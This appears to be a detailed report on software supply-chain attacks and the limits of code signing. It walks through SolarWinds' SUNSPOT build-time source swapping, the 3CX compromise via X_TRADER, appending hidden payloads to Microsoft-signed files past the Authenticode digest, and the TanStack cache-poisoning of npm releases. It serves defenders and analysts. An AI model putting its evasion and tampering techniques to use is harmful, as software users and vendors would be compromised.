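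Sometimes an authority can no longer revoke a certificate. It has to sign its list of revoked certificates, and Windows expects it to use the same intermediate certificate that it used to issue them. Once that intermediate certificate expires, the authority may have to destroy the key. Zhao and colleagues call the certificates left behind "ghost certificates", and 3,789 of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates in their data met the conditions. If malware signed with one of them has a timestamp, its signature can remain valid indefinitely.

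Revoking a certificate can cause genuine software to be flagged as malware. heise online's *Alleged malware* reports that macOS began warning users that older copies of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas browser contained malware, and moved them to the trash. The warnings apparently started because OpenAI had revoked its old certificate after the Axios incident. Users with up-to-date applications did not see them.

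OpenAI could delay revoking its old certificate without leaving users completely exposed, because it had arranged with Apple to stop new notarizations under that certificate. macOS would have blocked a fake application unless the user overrode the warning. ASUS did not have this option, because Windows does not require Microsoft to approve each new release of an ordinary program.

Revoking a certificate also does not fix the way the attackers got in. Innovative Extremist, a Thai company whose certificate has since been revoked, signed one of the infected games that Kaspersky examined, *Infestation: Survivor Stories*. Another Thai company, Electronics Extreme, then took over the game and signed at least three more infected copies with its own certificate.

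### BO Team, stopped before it shipped anything

In June 2025, a software developer asked Kaspersky for help after noticing attempts to connect to its system administrators' computers from accounts that had no reason to access them. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Supply chain attack* (2026), published in November, reports that a group known as BO Team, or Black Owl, had taken over nearly all the key parts of the company's network, including the systems that built its software and the server that signed it.

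The first traces of the attackers were on a Linux server that accepted login attempts from anywhere on the internet. They connected using a service account that required only a username and password, then spent several days exploring the internal network. They deleted the server's log, but investigators recovered part of it. The websites the attackers had tried to open included the documentation for Dependency-Track, a tool companies use to check the outside components in their software and detect supply-chain attacks.

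BO Team usually steals confidential data, disables the victim's systems with ransomware and boasts about it on Telegram. This time it destroyed nothing and kept quiet. It installed backdoors so that it could return if it lost access. Kaspersky inferred from this behavior, and from the compromise of the build systems and signing server, that the group was probably preparing a supply-chain attack. The developer and Kaspersky appear to have stopped the group before it reached its goal.

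The developer was in a worse position than ASUS seems to have been. BO Team controlled the build systems and the signing server, so it could have added malware before signing, as happened at Piriform, or gotten an altered program signed, as happened at ASUS. It had also taken over the company's web servers and DNS records, so it could have delivered the malicious program to customers. The company noticed the intrusion because of connection attempts from the wrong accounts. Checking its signed releases would not have revealed the intrusion, because BO Team had apparently not yet tampered with any.

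## SolarWinds: source code replaced while it was being compiled

The developer that BO Team attacked apparently noticed the intruders before they had tampered with a release, but SolarWinds, a company in Austin, Texas, did not notice its own intruders in time. Between March and June 2020, it released updates to Orion, its network monitoring platform, that contained a backdoor called SUNBURST. SolarWinds had built the updates on its usual machines and signed them with its own key.

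Orion was the company's most important product. It brought in 45% of revenue in the first nine months of 2020, according to the *Amended Complaint* (2024) in a later lawsuit by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which accused SolarWinds of misleading investors about its security. The customers included large companies and much of the federal government.

Of the well-documented attacks, SolarWinds is the clearest failure of premise 3, that what the release process signed came from the reviewed source with nothing added. Gorelik had to guess how the malware got into Piriform's CCleaner from where it sat in the finished program, but the SolarWinds investigators recovered the intruders' tool, which they named SUNSPOT. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis published in January 2021 while the security company was helping SolarWinds investigate, explains how the tool worked.

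### What SUNSPOT did on the build server

SUNBURST is the backdoor that customers received. A separate program, SUNSPOT, inserted it while running on a server where SolarWinds compiled Orion.

A scheduled task started SUNSPOT every time the server booted. Its name resembled that of a standard Windows component. It first gave itself debugging privileges, which let it read the memory of other running programs.

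SUNSPOT then checked the running programs every second for MSBuild, the Microsoft tool that runs Visual Studio builds. It checked this often because it had to change the source file after the build began but before the compiler read it.

After finding MSBuild, SUNSPOT checked whether it was building Orion. It read the command that had started MSBuild from the process's memory, which gave the location of the project. If the project was not Orion, SUNSPOT left the build alone.

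SUNSPOT then checked the source code. It carried an encrypted replacement for one of Orion's source files, along with the digest of the genuine file, which it compared with the digest of the file on the server's disk. It also checked the digest of its own replacement, in case the decryption had produced garbage. If either check failed, it did nothing to the build.

If both checks succeeded, SUNSPOT saved a backup of the genuine file. It wrote the malicious version under a temporary name and then moved it into the genuine file's place, probably so that the compiler could not read a half-written file. MSBuild then compiled the malicious version with the rest of Orion. When MSBuild finished, SUNSPOT put the genuine file back and deleted the backup.

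CrowdStrike notes that SUNSPOT could replace several files at once, but the copy it analysed replaced only one, which was enough for a complete backdoor.

### Reviewed source and compiled source

A software company normally keeps its source code in a repository, which records every change and who made it. To build a release, a server copies the code from the repository and compiles the copy, which is supposed to be identical to the original. At SolarWinds, the copy matched the repository before and after the build but differed from it while the compiler was reading it.

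SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, from May 2021, states that the intruders did not modify the repository. A programmer who opened the repository's copy of the file that was replaced during compilation would have seen the approved version, with a correct history. Someone who logged in to the build server an hour after a build would also have seen the approved version.

The intruders also had to keep the build from failing, because an engineer would have investigated a failure. The digest check guarded against the most likely cause, a change to the targeted file after the intruders had made their replacement from it. If a SolarWinds programmer had renamed a function in that file and updated the other files that used it, the replacement would still have had the old name. Without the check, the compiler would have stopped with an error, and the engineer would have opened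 the file, found nothing wrong with it, and become suspicious. With the check, SUNSPOT would have skipped that build, and SolarWinds would have shipped a clean release.

Compilers also print warnings about code that is legal but questionable. The intruders surrounded their additions with instructions that switched off warnings for those lines, so the additions produced no new warnings in the build log. The code that launched SUNBURST ran it in the background and ignored any error in starting it, so a failed start would not have disrupted Orion.

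Killing SUNSPOT in the middle of a build might have left the malicious file on the disk, so the attackers gave it a stop signal that let it finish the current job and restore the source code first. It kept an encrypted log, disguised as a VMware log, with a numbered error for each step that could fail, including restoring the original file.

### Why SolarWinds signed the result

After the build, SolarWinds signed the altered software and sent it out through its normal update process (Krebs on Security, 2021). Nothing about the file would have caused it to be rejected at signing, because it was a new version of Orion, built on the usual server when a release was due.

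The signature is calculated from the compiled file, not the source code. Compiling the approved source would have produced a slightly different file with a different digest, but SolarWinds had only compiled the altered version, so it had no such file for comparison.

The other three premises seem to have held. SolarWinds' own release process signed the file, and customers received exactly that file. The compiler also appears to have been sound. The tampered linker that Kaspersky reported produced something other than what its inputs called for, but SolarWinds' compiler accurately translated the file it was given, so checking the build tools for alterations would not have found the problem.

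### From first access to discovery

SolarWinds revised its estimate of when the intrusion began to an earlier date as it learned more. Its *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, from January 2021, begins the timeline in September 2019, with the earliest suspicious activity investigators had found by then. The company's published timeline gave the date as September 4, which many accounts still repeat. By May 2021, SolarWinds had evidence that the intruders had been in its systems for at least nine months before October 2019, or since about January 2019.

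The SEC also gives January 2019 as the earliest confirmed access. It alleges that the intruders connected remotely through SolarWinds' virtual private network, using a local administrator account and a device the company did not manage. A network engineer had warned in June 2018 that someone who used this gap "can basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late".

SolarWinds could not determine how the intruders got the account. It named three likely ways: exploiting an unknown flaw in another company's product, guessing passwords, or tricking an employee. The SEC says the intruders may have had access even earlier by some other means.

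The attackers used the time to study SolarWinds, reading employees' email and moving files that the company believes contained source code for Orion and other products. CrowdStrike concluded that they must have understood how SolarWinds built Orion before they wrote SUNSPOT.

The October 2019 version of Orion contained changes that appear to have had no purpose except to test whether the intruders could insert code into a build. Krebs on Security reports that SolarWinds sent this version to customers. The intruders could therefore see, at little risk, whether altered code would get through compilation, testing, signing and distribution without anyone objecting.

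SolarWinds dates the version of SUNSPOT that inserted the real backdoor to February 20, 2020, and the copy that CrowdStrike analysed has a build timestamp from the same day. The affected releases came out between March and June. According to the SEC, the intruders altered three builds in all.

In June 2020 the attackers removed the malware from SolarWinds' build environment. After that, the company was presumably compiling its reviewed source again, so anyone who inspected a new build that autumn would have found it clean, even though customers' servers were still running the compromised, signed releases from the spring.

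SolarWinds learned of the backdoor on December 12, 2020, about nine months after the first affected release. The CCleaner and DAEMON Tools backdoors each lasted about a month. A lucky find involving a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, helped investigators work out what had happened, according to TechTarget's *SolarWinds response team recounts early days of attack*.

FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, the first public report on the backdoor, now attributes the attack to APT29, a group that the US government identifies with Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* calls the same attackers Nobelium. CrowdStrike's analysis did not attribute the attack.

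### Up to 18,000 downloads and about 100 victims

The best-known number from this attack is 18,000, and people often misuse it. In December 2020, as Krebs on Security (2020) reported, SolarWinds told the SEC that Orion had about 33,000 customers and that fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed an affected version. The company later explained that the figure came from its download records. Some customers downloaded an affected version and never installed it, so the number of installations was lower, but SolarWinds did not say by how much. (The SEC's complaint has "more than 18,000" customers receiving the compromised products, which does not fit SolarWinds' upper limit.)

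Far fewer customers suffered a further attack. The attackers could use SUNBURST only after it contacted their server, and on most machines where it did, nothing more happened. SolarWinds estimated in May 2021 that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. It based this estimate on a sample of records of the internet addresses that computers had looked up, so the figure is less reliable than the count of 40 machines from the CCleaner attackers' own database.

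The US government identified roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies that the attackers had targeted, according to SecurityWeek. That is slightly more than SolarWinds' estimate, but the government's count may include targets that the attackers didn't reach through SUNBURST.

On either count, the attackers pursued fewer than 1% of the customers who had downloaded an affected version. On the networks that interested them most, they used SUNBURST to install a second program, TEARDROP. By January 2021, investigators had found it at the departments of Commerce, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and at the office that administers the federal courts, according to Krebs on Security.

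### How FireEye found it

The security company FireEye was one of the victims. In *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, Mandia (2021) told Congress that the discovery began in late November 2020 with an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes for FireEye's network. Employees often register new phones when popular models come out, but FireEye asked this employee, who had not registered one.

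More than a hundred people worked on the investigation. On December 8 FireEye announced that a state-sponsored attacker had broken in and gained access to the tools FireEye used to test its customers' defences. The company still did not know how the attacker had got in.

The earliest trace of the intrusion was on a server running Orion. FireEye's chief executive recalled in an interview for WGBH's *How a Cybersecurity Firm Uncovered the Massive Computer Hack* (2020) that the staff could find nothing bad on this server but had no earlier evidence from anywhere else, so they decided to take Orion apart. The update contained more than 18,000 files, over 4,000 of them executable. FireEye's analysts turned these back into millions of lines of readable code, where they found SUNBURST.

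FireEye told SolarWinds about SUNBURST on December 12 and published its findings the next day. FireEye had also found a way to make the malware shut down, and it worked with Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy to trigger the shutdown on infected machines. This did not remove the attackers from networks where they had already installed other malware.

Nobody else had reported the backdoor before then. The Washington Times (2021) reports that Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, pointed out at a hearing that the government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity effort had missed it. FireEye itself had been running the altered software for some time, and looked for a backdoor in Orion only because the attackers had revealed themselves elsewhere.

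### Two customers who asked earlier

SolarWinds might have found the backdoor sooner. In January 2021 it disclosed that two customers had contacted its support staff in 2020 about activity that, in hindsight, was probably related to SUNBURST. SolarWinds investigated the first case with the customer and two outside security companies but did not find the cause. The second customer contacted it in November 2020, and SolarWinds again did not find the backdoor.

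The SEC's account is less flattering to SolarWinds. It says that the first customer was a federal agency, which it does not name, and that the attack there took place in May 2020. In July a SolarWinds engineer wrote of being "spooked" by what Orion had done on the agency's server. Timothy Brown, the company's head of security, thought that either the attacker was already inside the agency's network or someone was trying to use Orion in a larger attack.

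The second customer, a cybersecurity company, was attacked in October. The SEC alleges that SolarWinds employees, including Brown, noticed the similarity between the two attacks. The similarity made the second explanation much more likely. But when the customer asked whether SolarWinds had seen anything like it before, an employee said no, and then wrote to a colleague, "[W]ell I just lied."

These allegations never went to trial. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and cannot bring it again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the dismissal as an exercise of the agency's discretion and does not say whether the allegations were true.

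If the SEC's version is right, an honest answer from SolarWinds in October could have led to the attack being discovered up to two months earlier. Each customer knew only about its own network, while SolarWinds had both reports and the source code to compare with the shipped program. I am less sure that the first inquiry should have been enough, because two outside security companies had investigated it and found nothing, and by July the intruders had already removed their malware from the build environment.

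### Stricter code review

More careful review would almost certainly not have stopped the attack, because the file that reviewers read was not the one that was compiled. Extra reviewers for each change to Orion would have been checking the same clean version, and so would automated tools that scan the repository for dangerous code.

Comparing digests would not have helped much either, unless SolarWinds had done it during the build. Checking the build server's files against the repository just before or just after the build would have found no difference. The comparison had to cover the source code the compiler actually read, and it had to run somewhere the intruders did not control.

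The SEC emphasized SolarWinds' failure to follow its own rules for secure development. In June 2020, for example, an employee warned that those rules did not cover a server used for one of Orion's programs. Better security testing might have closed the remote-access gap that the intruders allegedly used. But rules for writing and reviewing source code would not have stopped SUNSPOT.

Code review may still have influenced the attack. The intruders were inside SolarWinds' network for months and apparently had copies of the source code, yet they did not change the code in the repository. A malicious change there would have stayed in the history under somebody's name, where a colleague could have questioned it. Tampering with the build took more work, and the intruders most likely chose it because hardly anyone inspected the build server, while people did look at the repository.

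Monitoring the build server more closely would have been more likely to expose the attack. SUNSPOT added a scheduled task, gave itself debugging privileges and read the build tool's memory, none of which a build server normally needs. SolarWinds could also have compiled the same source on a separate machine and compared the results, and it later redesigned its build system to do this.

### A better-guarded signing key

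The intruders did not need SolarWinds's signing key, because SolarWinds was going to sign the altered build anyway. Some people remember the case as the theft of that key, but the published investigations describe no such theft.

A hardware module holding the signing key would have signed the same file. A second approver might have questioned ASUS's old updater, but one at SolarWinds would have seen the expected version of Orion arriving from the expected server. Comparing the signing records with the release list afterwards would not have revealed the attack, because every signature belonged to a planned release.

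The signer could have caught the attack only by asking for evidence that the file came from the reviewed source. A statement from the build server would not have been enough, because the server had fetched the right source code and run the right compiler, and its record of both would have been accurate.

### A check by the customer

A customer who checked the signature would have found it valid, and the file would have matched any digest SolarWinds published. Comparing copies with another customer would not have revealed the change, because both would have had the same altered file.

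Some organisations try out updates on a test machine first, and they could easily have concluded that this one was safe. CISA's *Malware Analysis Report* explains that SUNBURST would not run if it detected certain security software. On a test machine without internet access, it could not have contacted the attackers' server, so there would have been no suspicious traffic.

FireEye, a SolarWinds customer, found the backdoor by examining the update, but it specialises in this kind of work, had already spent weeks investigating and had strong evidence pointing to the Orion server. Its chief executive said that most companies could not have done the same. The Record reported that he also told senators there was no easy trick for finding a backdoor in a trusted product. A company that uses hundreds of programs cannot decompile every update.

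Customers had a better chance of stopping what came after the update than the update itself. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, blocked an attempt to download Cobalt Strike, a tool for controlling other people's computers, onto one of its SolarWinds servers. It isolated the server and investigated, but did not discover that the signed software was the source. It thought the attempt was a one-off until it learned on December 13 that SolarWinds' updates had been compromised.

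The simplest protection was to run Orion on a server without internet access, which did not depend on detecting the backdoor. SolarWinds points out that SUNBURST could do nothing on such a server, even after the customer had installed it with its valid signature, because it could not reach the attackers.

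## 3CX: a signed installer with an altered Microsoft file inside

3CX makes software for phone calls over the internet, so its customers could not keep the program offline the way SolarWinds customers could with Orion. In March 2023, 3CX sent out versions of its desktop application that contained malware and carried the company's own valid signature. The company reported having more than 600,000 customers and 12 million users (Krebs, 2023).

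3CX listed two affected versions for Windows (18.12.407 and 18.12.416) and four for the Mac (18.11.1213, 18.12.402, 18.12.407 and 18.12.416). Version 18.11.1213 was infected on the Mac, but the Windows edition with the same number was the last known good one, according to *Red flags flew over software supply chain-compromised 3CX update*, an analysis by ReversingLabs, which sells tools for inspecting software.

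The attackers got into 3CX after an employee installed a program with a valid signature from Trading Technologies, which makes software for futures traders. 3CX then signed its own application, which the attackers had infected. The Windows version contained a Microsoft library to which the attackers had added malware, but Windows still accepted Microsoft's signature on it.

### X_TRADER, signed after its maker had retired it

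Trading Technologies announced in September 2018 that it would retire X_TRADER, a professional trading program, and did so in April 2020. In November 2021, attackers used the company's certificate to sign a version with a backdoor and put it on the company's website, where it stayed until August 2022. The journalist Kim Zetter reports in *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* that 97 people downloaded the backdoored version.

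The signature proved that someone had signed the installer with Trading Technologies' key and that the installer had not changed since, but not that Trading Technologies had released it. The company no longer had a release process for X_TRADER, so nobody there had a proper reason to sign a new version, and premise 2 was false however the attackers got the installer signed. They may have copied the key, used the company's signing system or taken over a build server, as at SolarWinds. Trading Technologies told Zetter that it would struggle to find out, because in 2020 it had turned off everything that ran X_TRADER.

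As with the old ASUS updater, comparing signing records with planned releases might have exposed the attack, unless the attackers had copied the key. A new signature on a retired product should have stood out even more.

Revoking the certificate should also have been easier than at ASUS. Trading Technologies said it had not used the certificate for any other product, so revoking it would not have broken software that customers still needed. The certificate expired in October 2022, and nobody had revoked it when Zetter wrote about the attack the following April. The failure to revoke it could still matter after it expired if the signature had a timestamp.

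In February 2022, Google's threat researchers discovered that North Korean hackers had planted code on Trading Technologies' website to attack visitors' browsers. The site was also offering the infected X_TRADER installer at the time, but the researchers were apparently unaware of it.

### From a home computer to the build servers

3CX hired Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, to investigate. 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* describes how the attackers got from X_TRADER to the desktop application.

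In 2022 a 3CX employee installed X_TRADER on a personal computer. CRN dates the download to April, though Zetter reports that Mandiant did not know exactly when it happened or why the employee wanted the program. The backdoor gave the attackers full control of the computer, and Mandiant believes they used it to steal the employee's 3CX login. Two days after infecting the computer, they used that login to connect to 3CX's network through its virtual private network.

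The attackers moved between machines with a publicly available tool, renamed after a component of Windows' built-in antivirus program, and collected more passwords on the way. Eventually they reached the environments where 3CX built its Windows and Mac applications, and in both they installed malware designed to keep running. Mandiant attributed the attack to a group it calls UNC4736, which it linked to North Korea with high confidence.

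Mandiant said this was the first time it had seen one software supply-chain attack lead to another. Trading Technologies objected that 3CX was neither its supplier nor its customer, that X_TRADER was a niche product for institutions, and that nobody had any reason to download it after early 2020. At the time, it had had only about a week to look into Mandiant's findings. In its first statement, the company said it knew "with certainty" that this was not a supply-chain attack, but it later removed that sentence, according to TechTarget's *Mandiant*.

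The objection has some force, because The Record's *Mandiant* defines a supply-chain attack as one that reaches a victim through a trusted third party already in its network, and X_TRADER was on an employee's own computer. But the people who downloaded X_TRADER got malware from its maker's website with its maker's signature, so it was a supply-chain attack on them, however the break-in at 3CX is classified. Symantec found four other infected organisations, two in the energy sector and two in financial trading.

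The disagreement also exposes a gap in premise 4, that the parts and tools the developer took from others were sound. X_TRADER was neither part of 3CX's application nor a tool 3CX used to build anything, so a complete list of 3CX's suppliers would not have included Trading Technologies. Yet the attackers reached the build servers because an employee ran X_TRADER on a computer from which they could steal a 3CX login. Checking suppliers more carefully would have helped 3CX less than making sure that a password stolen from a home computer could not give access to a build server.

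### 3CX's signature on the desktop application

The infected application reached customers through 3CX's normal update function, according to Cisco Talos' *3CX Softphone Supply Chain Compromise*. The signature showed that the application came from 3CX, but not what had happened on the build servers before it was signed.

3CX built the application with Electron, a framework for making desktop programs out of web technology. Electron comes with a library called ffmpeg, which handles audio and video. The attackers replaced the Windows copy of ffmpeg with one containing their own code.

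3CX first said that an "upstream library" had become infected, which would have made this a failure of premise 4. The developers of FFmpeg, the open-source project behind the library, replied that they publish only source code, so the infected file could not have come from them. ReversingLabs suggested that the attackers had replaced files in the repository from which 3CX's build fetched Electron, but could not tell whether 3CX or somebody else ran that repository. Mandiant later found that the attackers had controlled both build environments. So premise 3 more likely failed, because the libraries were probably sound until the attackers replaced them inside 3CX.

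ReversingLabs found 3CX's signature on two malicious copies of ffmpeg. Blackpoint Cyber's *A Deep Dive Into the 3CXDesktopApp Security Vulnerability* compared a clean copy that 3CX had signed with a malicious copy that 3CX had not signed. Both can be right, because ReversingLabs lists three different malicious files. ReversingLabs thinks 3CX's build automatically signed whatever components it fetched. If so, 3CX's signature on any copy of ffmpeg, clean or malicious, showed only that the file had passed through the build.

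The Mac version of the attack was simpler and did not need a Microsoft file to conceal the malware. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025) describes a malicious library inside the installer package.

Apple's notarization scan looks only for known malware, so it could not have made up for a compromised build server. Apple does not compile the developer's source code or compare the program with what reviewers approved.

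ReversingLabs compared the last good Windows version with the first bad one and found several warning signs that 3CX might have noticed before release. Most of the libraries in the infected package had the same compilation time, to the second, on November 30, 2022, but ffmpeg's was on November 12. The Microsoft library had also changed after Microsoft signed it, although it did nothing new. ReversingLabs already knew which release was bad, and it sells software that makes this kind of comparison.

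A simpler check would have been to compare each ready-made library's digest with that of the original, on a machine the attackers did not control. 3CX would have had to check ffmpeg before signing it, because the signature becomes part of the file and changes its full digest.

### The bytes that Microsoft's signature did not cover

The attackers added encrypted malware to d3dcompiler_47.dll, a Microsoft library that prepares code for the graphics chip and usually comes with Electron. Anyone who opened the file's signature details in Windows would have seen a certificate issued to Microsoft and no sign of a problem.

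The digest of a Windows file leaves out the parts that signing changes. Microsoft's *MS13-098* (2013) lists them: the file's checksum, the two numbers that give the position and size of the signature area, and the signature area itself, which comes at the end of the file.

Microsoft hashes the parts of the file that the signature covers, signs the hash and stores the result in the file's signature area. The user's machine later computes the hash again and checks it against the signed value. An attacker can add data to the end of the signature area without changing the hash, so the check still succeeds.

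Windows rejects a file if anything comes after the signature area, but the digest leaves out the size of that area. An attacker can therefore increase the size until the area includes x and nothing comes after it. ReversingLabs found traces of SigFlip, a free tool for altering signed Windows files without breaking their signatures, in the 3CX library.

The added data could not run by itself, so the attackers also needed the altered ffmpeg. When the application started, ffmpeg opened the Microsoft library, searched it for an eight-byte marker, decrypted the data after the marker and ran it. This code downloaded icon files from the code-hosting site GitHub. The attackers had likewise appended the encrypted addresses of their servers to these otherwise harmless icons.

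Premise 1 was false for the Microsoft library, because the file that arrived was not exactly the file Microsoft had signed. It was true for the installer. The digest that 3CX signed covered everything packed into the installer, including the data hidden in the library, so the attackers must have altered the library before 3CX signed the installer. Microsoft's signature still proved that the library's own code came from Microsoft, but it did not protect the rest of the file, just as a signature on a model does not protect files left out of its signed list.

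A SHA-256 digest of the library would have exposed the change, because it covers every byte of the file. But anyone checking it would have needed the genuine library's digest from a source they trusted.

### A stricter check that stayed optional

Microsoft had known about this weakness for almost ten years. In 2013 it learned that attackers were altering legitimate installers that downloaded the rest of a program from the internet. The installers' makers had put the download address in the signature area so that they could customise an installer without signing it again. Attackers replaced the address with one that led to malware, and the signature remained valid.

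On December 10, 2013, Microsoft released a fix for CVE-2013-3900 that makes Windows treat a file as unsigned if anything but zeroes follows the signature data. Microsoft planned to turn the fix on for everyone in June 2014, then postponed it to August. On July 29 it dropped the plan, explaining in an advisory updated that day that the impact on existing software could be high (Microsoft, 2013).

Many ordinary programs used the space. Microsoft's *Caveats for Authenticode Code Signing* shows tracking data in an old Chrome installer, and a commenter on the article reported that Opera's installer used the space the same way. The commenter guessed that Microsoft could not legally make a change that might interfere with installing a competing browser, but Microsoft's advisory does not mention this.

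The stricter check also has a gap: a signer can put unsigned data inside the signature data, in a field that Microsoft expected to hold only a timestamp. In August 2014, Dropbox began using this field for about a kilobyte of data that linked each installer to a user's account. Windows accepted the signature even with the stricter check on.

The check is still optional. Microsoft does not plan to enforce the stricter behavior by default on supported versions of Windows, according to its statement in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Rapid7's *CVE-2013-3900* had the same text in August 2026. Current versions of Windows 10 and 11 include the code for the check, but someone has to turn it on in the registry, Windows' database of settings. gHacks' *Malware exploits decade old Windows bug, which has an opt-in fix* warned that upgrading to Windows 11 might remove the setting.

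In *Exploring CVE-2013-3900*, McMillan (2023) turned on the fix and tested an installer that had extra data in the signature area. Windows no longer showed a signature in the file's properties, but it still ran the installer and described the publisher as verified.

The stricter check probably would not have stopped the 3CX malware from running either. Windows normally loads unsigned libraries, and in any case ffmpeg only had to read the hidden data from the Microsoft file. The check could have helped security software that trusts files signed by Microsoft, or an organisation that allows only signed files. The attackers used Microsoft's signature to avoid suspicion, but it's hard to say how much this helped them, because some security products caught the application anyway.

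### A week of alarms

On March 22, 2023, a customer whose SentinelOne security software had flagged an update to 3CX's desktop application asked on the company's forum whether others were seeing similar alerts. Ars Technica's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* reports that some users decided these were false alarms and exempted the application. According to TechTarget, the forum's moderators appeared to blame SentinelOne and told customers to contact that company.

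3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, said the company had submitted the application to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus scanners, and had gotten the "all clear". 3CX therefore considered SentinelOne's alarm a mistake, which Galea said was not unusual for internet phone applications, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023). The company checked again a few days later and got the same result.

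The second check added little because it repeated the first. A scanner that missed the malware one day would probably miss it again a few days later, before anyone had reported it. Almost every scanner had also missed the CCleaner backdoor.

Running the application on a test machine might not have settled the question either. Cisco Talos found that the malware waited seven days before acting, and MITRE describes a random delay of one to four weeks. 3CX could have learned more by asking SentinelOne what its software had detected, or by comparing the new release with the previous one.

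On March 29, the security companies SentinelOne, CrowdStrike and Sophos publicly reported that the application was compromised. Galea said 3CX understood the extent of the attack only after CrowdStrike gave it full details. On March 30, 3CX confirmed the attack, told customers to uninstall the application and recommended its web version instead. It also promised a rebuilt application with a new certificate.

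Nobody has published a count of the customers who installed an infected version. Mandiant told Zetter that it did not know how many had downloaded one, so the figure of 600,000 customers is only the number that might have been exposed. 3CX said on March 30 that the vast majority of systems with the infected files had received no further malware. It was early to be sure, but later findings are consistent with the statement. Kaspersky found that the attackers had pursued only a small subset of the infected customers, including cryptocurrency companies, and MITRE also lists defence companies among the targets.

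### Suppliers compromised since 3CX

Google's Vanderlee and Carrera wrote in *Batten Down Your Packages* (July 2026) that tampering with a software vendor's source code or update system "remains rare". Most of the largest supply-chain attacks they tracked in 2025 and early 2026 instead went through open-source packages and developer tools. These attacks take less planning but are usually discovered much sooner.

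Vanderlee and Carrera's examples include the malicious version of Axios that ran in OpenAI's signing process in March 2026. People download Axios more than 100 million times a week, and tens of thousands of other packages depend on it. Vanderlee and Carrera attribute the attack to a North Korean group. The attackers had tricked their way into an Axios maintainer's account, and the malicious versions were available for less than three hours.

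Unlike X_TRADER at 3CX, Axios was software that OpenAI's own release process downloaded and ran, so premise 4 plainly failed here. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend waiting at least 24 hours before installing a newly published package, so that others have time to find malware in it. That wait would have kept the malicious Axios out of OpenAI's signing process, but it would not have protected the 3CX employee, because the infected X_TRADER was on its maker's website for about nine months without anyone noticing.

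## Signed build records and repeated builds: what was tried after SolarWinds

At SolarWinds, and most likely at Piriform and 3CX, the malware got in after the source code was reviewed but before the finished program was signed. An ordinary signature can't show whether the build step in between went as it should (premise 3). The two main technical ways to check are to have the build system sign a record of how it made each file, or to build the same source code in separate places and compare the results.

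### What a build record contains

A build record, or provenance attestation, is a signed statement of which system built a file, from which source code and by which steps. The SLSA standard (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a format for it. The record gives the digests of the files that the build produced, which tie it to those files. It names the source repository and any settings that people outside the build system chose, and it can give the digest of the exact source version. It also identifies the build system and usually the particular run. The build system normally signs the record, not the developer, so anyone checking it must know whose signature to accept for each system. For example, GitHub can sign for its own build service, GitHub Actions, but not for Google's.

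The record can leave out things that affect the build. Its list of outside components needs only "best effort" completeness, even at the standard's third level. The record also doesn't directly show the build's use of caches, where a build system stores downloaded material for reuse. Under the standard, anyone who trusts the build system also trusts it to keep its caches clean.

Requiring build records would have made the ASUS attack harder. The altered updater did not come from a build, so intruders with only the signing key could not have supplied a genuine record for it. But customers' computers would have had to check for that record, and the standard Windows and Mac checks do not include this step.

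### TanStack: valid records for 84 malicious packages

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building websites. Developers download them from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. When TanStack's release process runs on GitHub, it gets a short-lived credential that proves to npm which project and process it belongs to. The project therefore doesn't need to keep a password that somebody could steal.

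On May 11, 2026, an attacker used this arrangement to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, all with cryptographically valid build records. TanStack's *Postmortem*, published the same day, explains how.

The attacker began by proposing a change to TanStack's code, as anyone can do with an open-source project. TanStack's main tests did not run on the proposal, because they needed a maintainer's approval. But another automated job, which measured the size of the packages, ran without approval and built the attacker's code. TanStack had tried to give this job read-only access, but it could still write to a cache that the release process also used. The attacker's code left altered material in that cache. Two minutes after the job saved the cache, the attacker removed the changes from the proposal and closed it, so a maintainer who looked later would have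 seen no changes.

Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the release process. The process loaded the altered cache and ran the attacker's code, which took the credential from the machine's memory and published the packages directly to npm. The release process had already skipped its own publishing step because the tests had failed. The maintainer had accepted a second change in the meantime, and the same thing happened with that change.

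The attack therefore broke premise 2 as well as premise 3. The authorised process had not published anything, but code that was not part of it used its credential to publish. TanStack writes that its publishing workflow "was not compromised", which is true in the sense that nobody had edited the workflow.

The security company StepSecurity detected the attack. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026), the company's account, reproduces the build record from one of the malicious packages. The record correctly lists TanStack's repository, its main branch, its release process, GitHub's build service and the run number. But the package itself was plainly wrong. It had 124 files, compared with 101 in an earlier clean version, and was 3.7 times as large when unpacked. Most of the extra size came from one 2.3-megabyte file that the package's own settings should have excluded.

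An outside researcher reported the packages about half an hour after the first ones appeared. TanStack had no alarm of its own and admits it was lucky. The malware broke the tests, so the normal publishing step never ran. That step would have produced cleaner-looking packages. A more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

Half an hour was enough for the malware to spread. It stole credentials from the machines that installed it and used them to publish infected versions of other projects' packages. The attack eventually affected more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. It also led OpenAI to replace its signing certificates for the second time in 2026. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to TanStack supply chain cyber attack*, the attackers took only a small amount of credential material from OpenAI and did not alter its code.

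### The reply from SLSA's maintainers

Kurmi and several others described the malicious packages as having valid records at SLSA's third level. That would have counted against the standard, because the third level is supposed to resist this kind of attack. SLSA's maintainers replied that the records were valid but the build system behind them met only the second level.

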